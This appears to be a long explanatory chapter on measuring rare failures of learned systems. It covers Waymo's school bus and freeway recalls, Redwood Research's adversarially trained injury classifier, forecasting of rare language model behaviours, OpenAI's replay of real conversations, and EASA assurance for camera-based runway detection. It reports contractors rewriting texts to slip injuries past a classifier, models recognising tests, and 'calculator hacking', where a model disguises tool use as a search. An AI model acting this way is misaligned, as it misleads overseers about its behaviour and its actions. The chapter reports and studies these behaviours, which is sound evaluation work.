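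To predict whether a bus is about to move, software must be trained on examples of buses that pull up, wait while children board, and then leave. If the fault was in prediction, as Waymo told NHTSA, thousands of pictures of lights and stop arms would have done little to correct it.

### Missing data, wrong priorities or wrong answers

The documented cases point to at least three different causes.

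| Case | What the car did | Explanation on record |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | Stopped, then drove around the bus | Waymo said the signals were not visible from the car's angle |
| Cases covered by the December recall | Stopped or slowed, then drove on | The software calculated that the car was blocking the bus |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Stopped, sent a question to a remote worker, then drove on | The worker gave the wrong answer |
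| Other cases after the fix | Passed the bus | NHTSA is still investigating |

In the recall cases, the fault lay in a prediction and in the priority the software gave it. The law is unusually clear about what the car must do. The software has to learn from examples what a stop arm looks like, but engineers can write a rule that the car must stay stopped once it recognises an active one. Waymo's remedy was a rule change of this kind and needed no new pictures of buses. The new software no longer puts getting out of a bus's way ahead of staying stopped for its signals.

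Training data may still have contributed to the failure. Waymo has not said whether the new prediction method was a network trained on different examples, or what those examples contained. Drivers may often pass a city bus at a stop, and a network trained on many city buses and few school buses could have learned to make the wrong predictions about both. This is speculation, but it fits the recall report's description as well as a programming mistake does.

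The January case had a different cause. The car stopped and sent its remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The question suggests that the software could not identify the signals on its own, so better training data on lights and stop arms might have made asking unnecessary. The December recordings were the right kind of data for this, but Waymo has not said whether it had used them in training by then. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the worker answered incorrectly.

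Human help of this kind limits a system's reliability to that of the people who answer. Suppose the fleet encounters 3,000 buses a week, the software sends a question about 5% of them, and the workers wrongly answer "No" to 1% of those questions. That alone gives

3,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 1.5 violations a week

These numbers are invented because Waymo has not published the real ones, but they show that workers who are right 99% of the time could still cause violations regularly. Workers also see the scene through the car's cameras, so whatever made the software uncertain, such as glare or a passing lorry, may mislead them too. If Waymo used their answers as labels, the mistakes would enter the training data, as eye doctors' mistakes did with the retinal photographs.

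NHTSA has requested most of the missing facts. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, it asked how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, how the software detects one, and what part remote workers play in deciding whether a car may proceed. It also requested video of each incident and an explanation of the software's decision. Neither NHTSA nor Waymo appears to have published the answers, and NTSB's investigation was still open when its preliminary account appeared in March 2026. Without Waymo's answers, outsiders cannot tell how many of the later violations better data would have prevented. Hafezizadeh did say that some cars passed a bus without stopping at all, which suggests that changing the software's priorities for cars already waiting would not have been enough.

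### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

In January 2026, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that the company's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, that none of the incidents in question involved a collision, and that Waymo is confident its performance around school buses is "superior to human drivers" (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). He had made a similar claim about the software fix in December, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025).

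The January scene gives him some support, since five human drivers passed the same bus. Human violations are also common in Austin, where the district recorded 10,000 to 12,000 a year before it worked with its camera supplier and now records a little over 7,000.

A fair comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers requires knowing how often each encounters a stopped bus. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would commit about 54 in a 36-week school year, or 0.8% of Austin's total. They did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.8% of the traffic that encountered stopped buses. At the lower violation rate after the fix, that threshold is about 0.3%. Waymo's Safety Board looked at human violation rates before it decided on the recall, but the recall report does not include them.

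The absence of collisions is reassuring but limited evidence. Austin and Atlanta had together reported about 30 violations by mid-January. By the rule of three, 30 violations without a collision show only that the chance of a collision per violation is probably below 10%. Waymo says the sensors and software that detect people and avoid collisions were working normally throughout. That should make the chance much smaller, because a car that wrongly passes a bus may still brake for a child.

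Thousands of encounters a week are enough to test for fairly common faults. At 3,000 a week, one week without a violation would show that the rate is probably below one in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 1,000 such weeks, or 19 years. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving at certain hours until it could "guarantee its vehicles will comply with the law", which is a stricter standard than a low rate of violations.

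### Keeping the cars away from the hazard

Those hours were 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and 3 to 7 in the afternoon, about a third of the day. The district was in effect asking Waymo to narrow its operational design domain. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo had complied or planned to (Topka, 2025). Waymo refused the district's request. The restriction would have removed most encounters with school buses in Austin, but Waymo would have lost the busy commuting hours. It would also have prevented the January violation, which happened at 7:55 in the morning.

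Waymo did restrict its cars when they drove into other hazards in 2026. On 20 April, an empty car detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

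Unlike a software fix, a restriction of this sort needs no new training data and leaves the driving software unchanged, so earlier miles still count as evidence about the conditions in which the cars still drive. It does require someone to know in advance where the hazard will be. School buses keep to a timetable, but floods can arrive before a forecast or map is updated. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

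Closed construction zones on freeways proved even harder. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars were warned of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the zone or may have prioritised avoiding another hazard. Failing to recognise the zone could come from missing data, while prioritising another hazard resembles the school bus fault.

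Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It installed new software between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo said the recent construction zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

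A restriction protects people only while it lasts, and it also stops the collection of in-situ data that would show whether the cars are ready to return. To keep collecting data, Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The California ban will stay until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. About 19 weeks passed between the return to freeways in June and the November events. Even if no car had entered a closed zone in that time, we could have concluded from the rule of three only that such events were probably rarer than one every six weeks.

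## A text filter trained for near-zero failure, and the estimation of rare failures

Waymo collected much of its evidence about school buses after its cars had broken the law. Developers can also search for failures before release, add them to the training data and repeat until they find no more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this on a language task that it hoped was simple enough for near-perfect results. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment.

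### Blocking every injury

One language model took three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second network, the classifier, estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced an injury, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a cut-off. An injury meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or cut, including illness and death. The team treated every injury that got past the classifier as a catastrophe.

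More than 100 people labelled about 390,000 texts for training and testing, though 25 of the labellers supplied over 95% of the labels. The team trained the first classifier on story extracts it had selected to contain more injuries than usual, then searched for failures in three rounds. First, contractors wrote texts by hand that described an injury but still got a low score. Then GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased those texts. Finally, contractors rewrote texts with the help of a program that suggested wording changes.

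| Source of training examples | Number | Share labelled as injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Story extracts | 166,210 | 10% |
| Texts written by hand to get past the classifier | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3's paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Texts rewritten with the program | 4,904 | 62% |

After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed one story extract for every text they added, so that any improvement would come from better examples rather than more of them.

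The team then tested the classifiers on 100,033 new extracts, chosen without regard to injuries. People found an injury in 2,447 of them. The first and last classifiers each missed two of these, and one in between missed three. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that the whole system's failure rate was 3.0 in 100,000 before the three rounds and 2.2 in 100,000 afterward, a difference well within the margin of error. Even the first classifier had reduced injuries about 800-fold.

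Much of this reliability came from a strict cut-off. The final system discarded any sentence with a score above 0.18%, and so lost about a quarter of the harmless ones. This loss mattered little, because the language model could always write another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A self-driving car could not use such a strict cut-off, because it would be unusable if it braked for a quarter of the harmless things it saw.

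Failures became harder to find. Without the program, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to get an injury past the first classifier and 44 minutes past the last. With the program, they took 13 and 26 minutes.

### Why people could still find failures

The failure rate on ordinary inputs is an average,

failure rate = Σ P(x) · F(x)

where P(x) is how often the text x occurs in use, and F(x) is 1 if the classifier misses an injury in x and 0 otherwise. A text that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the sum, however badly the classifier handles it. But a person who is looking for a failure can ignore P(x) and needs only one text for which F(x) is 1. Someone who read the final system's ordinary output would go through about 45,000 sentences, on average, before reaching an injury. A contractor with the program needed 26 minutes.

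The contractors could also write the last sentence themselves, including sentences that the language model would almost never produce. Training the classifier to block such sentences makes failures harder for a determined person to find but barely changes the sum. This may be why three rounds of searching doubled the time needed to find a failure but had no measurable effect on the ordinary failure rate.

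Later in 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* said that the project "fell well short" of its target and that the first announcement had been too positive. After the paper appeared, one researcher spent about 40 minutes writing a passage in which a character plainly dies a violent death. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to let it through.

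The training data contained few failures as blatant as that one. The team had asked contractors to get the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that somebody had died the day before. Many contractors also found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. The team retrained the classifier only once while the contractors were using the program. Redwood Research suspects that the classifier partly learned to recognise the contractors' writing style, which would be another shortcut. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it would have passed more than 99% of the rewritten validation texts, though labellers had found injuries in most of them. The team thinks its networks were too small to learn much from about 6,000 such examples.

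### Two misses or three

A test of 100,033 texts could hardly distinguish the classifiers. With two misses in 2,447 injuries, the true miss rate could plausibly be anything from about 0.01% to 0.3%. To have an 80% chance of showing that a new classifier had halved a failure rate of 3 in 100,000, the team would need about 410,000 labelled texts, even if it knew the old rate exactly. This estimate uses the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for cars.

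Labelling errors also limited how accurately the test could measure failures. Two people labelled each test text and disagreed on 0.39% of the texts, about 130 times the failure rate the team was trying to measure. A third person settled each disagreement, but if the first two both overlooked an injury that the classifier also missed, the test counted the miss as a success.

The filter also changes which texts matter. Imagine that the classifier accepts every continuation of one prompt and only one in 100 continuations of another. The system keeps trying until a sentence passes, so both prompts end up with one accepted sentence each. In a random sample of continuations, the second prompt has only a hundredth as many accepted sentences as the first. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each prompt the weight

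w = 1 / (share of its continuations that the classifier accepts)

A single miss on a prompt with a weight of 100 could raise the estimated failure rate sharply. The team thinks its test probably left out a few such misses, in which case the true rate is substantially higher than 2 or 3 in 100,000.

### From a thousand prompts to a billion

These difficulties are much greater for chatbots. By the rule of three, a chatbot service that answers a billion prompts a day could still fail a million times a day after a flawless test on 3,000 prompts.

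In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from a small test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the hundredth attempt. A prompt's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. Developers can estimate p even for prompts that have not yet failed, which partly avoids the curse of rarity because prompts that nearly fail also provide information.

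To forecast how large p will be for the worst of n prompts, Jones and colleagues first convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and can take any value, positive or negative. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, says that the largest of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family. The chance that a score exceeds some high value t is then roughly

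S(t) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(t − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(t − μ)/β)

where μ sets the position of the curve and β its spread. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, ln S(t) = −(t − μ)/β. One prompt in n has a score above the point where S(t) = 1/n, so that point is

ψ_n = μ + β · ln n

Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore raises the score by a fixed amount and multiplies −ln p by a fixed factor. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in their sample and extend it to larger n.

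Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in 10,000, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 1,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives a forecast of 2.25 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, which makes p about one in 180. For the worst of 100,000, the forecast is about 1.69, or one in 49. If the developers had collected only one answer per prompt, they would almost certainly have seen no failures.

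Small probabilities also add up when no prompt is especially dangerous. The chance of at least one harmful answer to n prompts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 prompts each have a chance of one in 100,000, this comes to 63%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They mostly measured the chance that Anthropic's Claude models of the time would produce one particular harmful sentence, because this can be calculated without generating thousands of answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve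 to all the scores.

An error of a factor of ten is large for high assurance, since a system forecast to fail once in a million times could actually fail once in 100,000. A smaller experiment counted a prompt as successful if the answer contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts 75% of the time.

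All these forecasts assume that prompts in use resemble those in the sample. This was true in the experiments because Jones and colleagues drew both from the same set of prompts. They point out that real attackers adapt their prompts to the model, as Redwood's contractors did. The line may also bend beyond the range of the sample. If one prompt in a million exploits a weakness that no prompt in the sample touches, the ten highest scores don't reflect it. The largest experiments stopped at a few hundred thousand prompts, so a forecast for a billion would extend the line several thousand times further than anyone checked.

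A newer method measures p for a single prompt with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes altering a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the alteration. Suppose the original gives a certain kind of harmful answer once in a million attempts and the altered copy gives it once in ten. A thousand answers from the copy contain about 100 harmful ones, and counting each as 1/100,000 of a failure recovers the original rate of one in a million. Sampling the original directly would take about a million answers to find one harmful one. As with staged cut-ins for self-driving cars, the correction works only for failures that can occur in the altered version, and it doesn't show which prompts people will send.

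### Replaying real conversations

Companies that run chatbots can build tests from millions of real prompts. OpenAI's researchers described such tests in December 2025, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers take conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and software removes identifying details. They cut each conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers grade real replies in the same way and compare the rates of misbehaviour with those from the test.

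Failure rates on prompts that people write or select for safety tests can differ greatly from rates in real use. OpenAI's usual tests include prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unacceptable answers to 21% of the harassment prompts, while in real use the harassment rate was 63 in 100,000 replies. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. They also do not reliably show trends. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both had no failures on the extremism prompts, but in real use the rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 in 100,000.

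Models can also recognise a test. When asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, often because of giveaways such as exam-style questions. It gave that label to only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will get a misleadingly good score.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the forecasts, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. In 13 cases, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and a comparable set of difficult prompts was available. The replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts predicted it in seven. The forecasts for older models were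 retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team revised its forecasts after release but before it looked at the results.

For GPT-5.4, the simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well as the replay. Its average score was slightly better, but the replay came closer in 11 of 20 categories. The replay was more useful where behaviour changed, coming closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

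Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own period of use, so that only the test environment differed. Most of the largest errors remained. They estimate that a perfect copy of the real environment would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5. In this case, the gap between the simulated and real environments contributed more to the error than the change in what people asked. However, the releases were only months apart, and the team does not claim that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

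Forecasts were less accurate when they used older prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with chatbots in 2023 and 2024. They were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. OpenAI suggests that people who volunteer their chats may leave out sensitive subjects, and that the uses of AI have changed since those conversations took place. Even so, WildChat lets outsiders make rough forecasts without access to a company's private data.

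All these comparisons depend on the grader. If it misses some kind of deception both before and after release, the forecast will match the measured rate and both will be too low.

### Failures nobody listed

Replaying conversations can also expose misbehaviour that nobody has written a test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team says an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. This is only one example, and the failure was fairly common. In related work, OpenAI uses models to look for real conversations in which the user's mood worsens, because these are about twice as likely to contain a violation of its rules for model behaviour.

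For GPT-5.4, the team searched about 700,000 real replies and found no new kind of misbehaviour. It assumed the search would catch any kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times. A failure with a true rate of 2.9 in 100,000 would be expected about 20 times in the sample, and would have only about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If the assumption holds, the team could therefore rule out new kinds of failure above that rate. This limit is about seven times the one the rule of three would give for a search that never missed a case.

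OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would happen almost 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The company therefore still relies on deliberate searches for rare and severe failures.

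### What generated examples cost and miss

Such searches need prompts that ordinary users seldom write, so developers must pay people to write them or have a model generate them. Redwood's team estimated that finding one failure of the first classifier by labelling random output would cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the rewriting program could find one for about $8. GPT-3's paraphrases were cheaper still, even though people had to label them and only 21% contained an injury. At about 33 cents a label, the price implied by the $10,000 estimate, each paraphrase containing an injury cost around $1.60, plus a little for computing. The comparison is rough, partly because the paraphrases had to get past a less strict cut-off.

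The paraphrases changed names and details but kept the main events, so all 12,514 were variations on at most 1,492 ideas. Ziegler and colleagues also tried training a language model to generate failures. No existing program could reliably detect injuries in a text, which was the classifier's own task, so they rewarded the model for texts on which two classifiers disagreed. Many of these were harmless texts that one classifier had wrongly blocked, and the model kept producing similar ones.

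Jones and colleagues compared prompts from a cheap model with prompts from a more capable one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. In some cases the cheap model was better value, because its larger number of prompts produced a worse failure. Using their forecasts to choose between the models gave the better choice 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. When the choice made a difference of more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

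Generated data can also stand in for the systems around a model. A coding assistant may call hundreds of tools in one task, and testers cannot safely let an unreleased model change live systems. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to choose the real record from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate for guessing, after the simulator received the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to online services. The original conversation helps less when the new model acts differently from the old one, as it may well do if it develops a dangerous new behaviour.

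## Camera-based aircraft landing: stating the data requirement before collecting the data

OpenAI could replay real conversations because millions of people already used its chatbots. A company that builds a camera-based landing system has no such data, since no passengers will fly with the system until a regulator approves it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore wants developers to state at the start which conditions the system must handle and what data it needs, and then show that they collected those data.

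### Finding a runway in a picture

Many large airports transmit radio beams that an autopilot can follow down to the runway. A camera could guide aircraft at airports without these beams, or serve as a check on the beams elsewhere. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage design based on one by the company Daedalean. First, a network draws a box around the runway. The software crops the picture to that box, and the second stage finds the runway's corners. The third stage uses geometry, with no learning, to calculate the aircraft's position from the corners.

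The geometry shows why distance makes the task hard. A runway of width W at distance d appears

w = f · W / d

pixels wide, where f depends on the camera. The pictures in LARD 2.0 are 1,024 pixels across and cover 60 degrees, so f is about 887. A runway 45 metres wide is then less than 7 pixels wide at 6,000 metres and about 143 pixels wide at 280 metres. If the software estimated distance from this width alone, an error of one pixel would put the aircraft roughly a kilometre out of place at the far end of the approach and two metres out at the near end. A real system also uses the runway's length and compares successive pictures, so it should do better.

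Aviation engineers decide how rare a failure must be based on what it could cause. European guidance for large aeroplanes uses the limits below. The last column is calculated with the rule of three.

| Worst effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level | Failure-free hours needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 10^-3 | D | 3,000 |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10^-5 | C | 300,000 |
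| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10^-7 | B | 30 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 | A | 3 billion |

The same landing system could belong in different rows. If a pilot can see the runway and would notice a wrong position, the effect may be no worse than major. If the system lands the aircraft with nobody watching, a wrong position could kill everyone on board. If flights last two hours, showing that such failures are rare enough would take 1.5 billion landings without one, and the world's airlines make roughly 40 million landings a year.

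Since testing cannot show rates this low, engineers give each ordinary program an assurance level, from A for the most dangerous failures to E for those with no effect on safety. Higher levels require more thorough development and checking. Much of the checking consists of tracing each piece of code to a written requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, points out that engineers cannot do this directly for a trained network, because the training algorithm produced its details.

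### What EASA asks of a learned component

EASA's substitute is learning assurance, which involves checking the data and the training as well as the finished network. When EASA proposed the idea, Aviation Today (2021) quoted its view that the main challenge was to guarantee adequate performance on "unseen operational data". The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, includes a visual landing system among its examples.

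Developers begin with the operational design domain. The domain in LARD 2.0 covers aircraft between 6,000 and 280 metres from the start of the runway, up to 3 degrees to either side of the runway's centreline and on a descent path of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees. The aircraft may bank by up to 30 degrees at 6,000 metres but only 10 degrees over the last 2,500 metres. The runway must have the painted stripes known as a piano, and the weather must be good.

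Single ranges like these are fairly easy to write down. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) write in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that the links between conditions, such as the effect of weather on landing speed, can be almost impossible to define in advance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) says that EASA makes the domain central to its method but gives developers no further guidance on defining it. Christensen, Köster and colleagues propose deriving the domain from data already collected. This can capture links that no expert thought of, but it reverses EASA's order of defining the domain before collecting the data. Developers cannot use a domain derived from their data to discover that the data lack an important condition.

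From the domain, developers derive requirements for the data. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give a detailed method for this, which they designed for cars and medical software as well as aircraft. They want requirements for four properties:

- Relevance is how well the data match the intended use. A runway detector might need pictures taken from the height and angle of the aircraft's own camera.
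- Completeness might call for pictures of every type of runway surface and every hour at which the system may operate.
- Accuracy concerns the labels. A requirement might say how far a labelled corner may lie from the real one, and where to put the label if snow hides the corner.
- Balance is the share of the data given to each group or condition. Hawkins and colleagues mention a kidney-failure model whose training records were 93.6% male, a fault that a written requirement for balance could have prevented.

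The developers must also justify these requirements, record how they collected and processed the data, and check the result against each requirement. Hawkins and colleagues want three separate datasets: one for building the model, one for the developers' own tests and one for final verification. A team trying to make the model fail collects the verification data and keeps it from the developers.

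None of this settles how much data is enough. Between 2022 and 2024, EASA ran a €1.475 million EU-funded research project whose first task was data completeness and representativeness. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that EASA's objectives include numerical limits on how much worse a network may do on new data, and evidence that it behaves stably across the whole domain.

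### Guidance still in draft

EASA has not yet turned learning assurance into binding rules. It describes its concept paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. On 10 November 2025 the agency formally proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would fit this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation.

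A third issue of the concept paper appeared in draft on 3 June 2026, according to EASA's (2026) paper for a conference of aviation regulators. The draft adds coverage of systems that operate with a human at a distance or with none present, and of learning methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. EASA accepted comments until 12 August.

The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard is also unfinished. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, its writers were working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

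Its first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will also go no higher than level C, so developers could not use it for a landing system whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues find that researchers have fitted learned systems into existing assurance methods up to level C in selected cases, such as a program that recognises runway signs, but that these methods are not sufficient above that level.

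### Ten conditions with five values each

To see what completeness would require, suppose the developers of a runway detector list ten conditions and divide each into five values:

1. the runway's surface and markings
2. its surroundings, such as city, forest or desert
3. the light
4. the weather
5. the ground cover, such as grass or snow
6. the state of the camera and its window
7. the distance to the runway
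8. the angle to the side of the centreline
9. the angle of descent
10. the angle of bank

The number of combinations is

5^10 = 9,765,625

A test aircraft that flew ten approaches a day on 200 days a year would make 2,000 approaches a year. Only the last four conditions vary much during an approach. If each approach passed through ten new combinations, the aircraft would still need 488 years to record every combination once.

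Cameras on airliners could record far more approaches, but most would show the same common combinations of conditions. If the rarest value of each of the ten conditions occurred 5% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would occur together in about one in 10 trillion pictures. Real conditions are linked, which makes some combinations impossible and others more common than this. For instance, snow on the ground tends to occur with low winter sun and a wet camera window. For cars, Hawkins and colleagues note that the domain may include several difficult conditions at once, but data meant to represent normal driving are unlikely to include such cases. They want the verification data to concentrate on them.

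One picture of each combination would also be very weak evidence. Showing that the detector misses fewer than 1% of runways in every combination would take about 300 pictures of each with no misses, or 2.9 billion pictures in all. If the developers divided each condition into ten values instead of five, there would be 10 billion combinations, about 1,000 times as many.

### Covering pairs and triples

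Software testers often compromise by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair of conditions has 25 pairs of values, so there are 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of values to cover. A single test covers 45 of them because it fixes a value for all ten conditions. Fewer than 50 well-chosen tests can cover all 1,125.

Covering every triple is harder but still manageable. There are 120 ways to choose three conditions and 125 sets of values for each choice, which makes 15,000 triples. A few hundred well-chosen tests can cover them, and a flight campaign could attempt that many in suitable weather.

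This compromise can miss failures that require more conditions to occur together. Suppose the detector misses a runway only when the markings are faded, the surface is wet, the sun is low and the aircraft is banking. Those four values occur together in one of every 625 possible combinations. If the tests are otherwise chosen at random, a suite of 45 tests designed to cover pairs has only about a 7% chance of including all four together. For 300 tests designed to cover triples, the chance is about 38%.

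The method suits ordinary software because many bugs there depend on only one or two conditions, and a program that handles a case correctly once will usually do so again. We have less reason to expect either from a neural network. It may find the runway in one picture of a wet surface under a low sun and miss it in the next, where glare covers a different corner. Covering pairs and triples of conditions is therefore a good way to find out whether a dataset lacks whole regions of the domain, but it is little help in estimating how often the detector fails. It also cannot reveal an eleventh condition that nobody listed.

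### Runway pictures from maps and simulators

Few public datasets of runway images exist. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides one, made mostly of synthetic images with some hand-labelled frames from real landing videos. It covered only single-runway airports, although airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

LARD 2.0 covers 260 airports and contains about 110,000 pictures, all synthetic. They come from three online maps (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator). For each of about 980 runways, software chose 30 camera positions at random within the domain, and each of the five programs drew the view from each position.

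Synthetic pictures are quick to label, because software that knows the position of the camera and the runway can calculate where the runway appears. But the team found that the public database of runway corners was often wrong by several metres, enough to make a label useless. The five programs also placed the corners in different positions. So the team labelled runway markings by hand in 500 pictures taken from directly above, trained a network to find the markings in the rest, and calculated corrected corners for each program. Labelling all the pictures from one program then took a few minutes. Any consistent error by that network would pass into the labels, however, as the eye doctors' shared oversights did.

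The team favoured completeness over representativeness by spreading the camera positions evenly over the allowed ranges, whereas real aircraft spend most of an approach near the centreline. Even so, the coverage is thin. Dividing each of the six parameters for the aircraft's position and orientation into five bands gives 15,625 combinations, and the 29,400 planned positions provide an average of fewer than two examples of each, spread across different airports. The collection also covers only good weather, one of the five weather values in the list of ten conditions, so it leaves out at least four-fifths of those 10 million combinations.

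The team removed more data during cleaning. It began with the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped 40, many because of poor satellite pictures. It later discarded about a quarter of the planned views, some because the camera would have been inside a hill and others because the runway markings were badly degraded or missing. Most of these faults probably came from the maps. But if some of the markings really were worn, the team removed cases that a landing system will have to handle, much as the first tests of the eye-screening system excluded unreadable photographs.

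### Scores on synthetic runways

Bougacha and colleagues trained detectors on half of the airports and tested them on the other half, so no test runway had appeared in training. They measured average precision, which is high when a detector finds most runways and raises few false alarms. Their first detector scored 0.967 out of 1 when a predicted box had to overlap the true box by at least half to count as correct, and 0.812 when the required overlap was three-quarters. Distant runways may explain part of this fall because their boxes are small. For a box seven pixels wide, a sideways error of one pixel reduces the overlap to 6/8, or 75%.

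They then compared detectors trained on pictures from different simulators. One trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane pictures but poorly on those from the other four simulators. A detector trained on all five had the best average, and those trained on four came close, even on pictures from the simulator they had not trained on. This suggests that training on a variety of simulators helps with an unfamiliar one. But pictures from a real camera may differ from all the simulated ones in ways that the simulators do not differ from one another, for example in noise, reflections and the view through rain.

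These experiments did not include real footage, so they do not show how large that difference is. The frames in the first LARD collection allow such a test. Bougacha and colleagues cite a detector, YOLO-RWY, whose developers reported significant gains on both ordinary and difficult real pictures. That detector had to find only one runway in each picture, which is an easier task.

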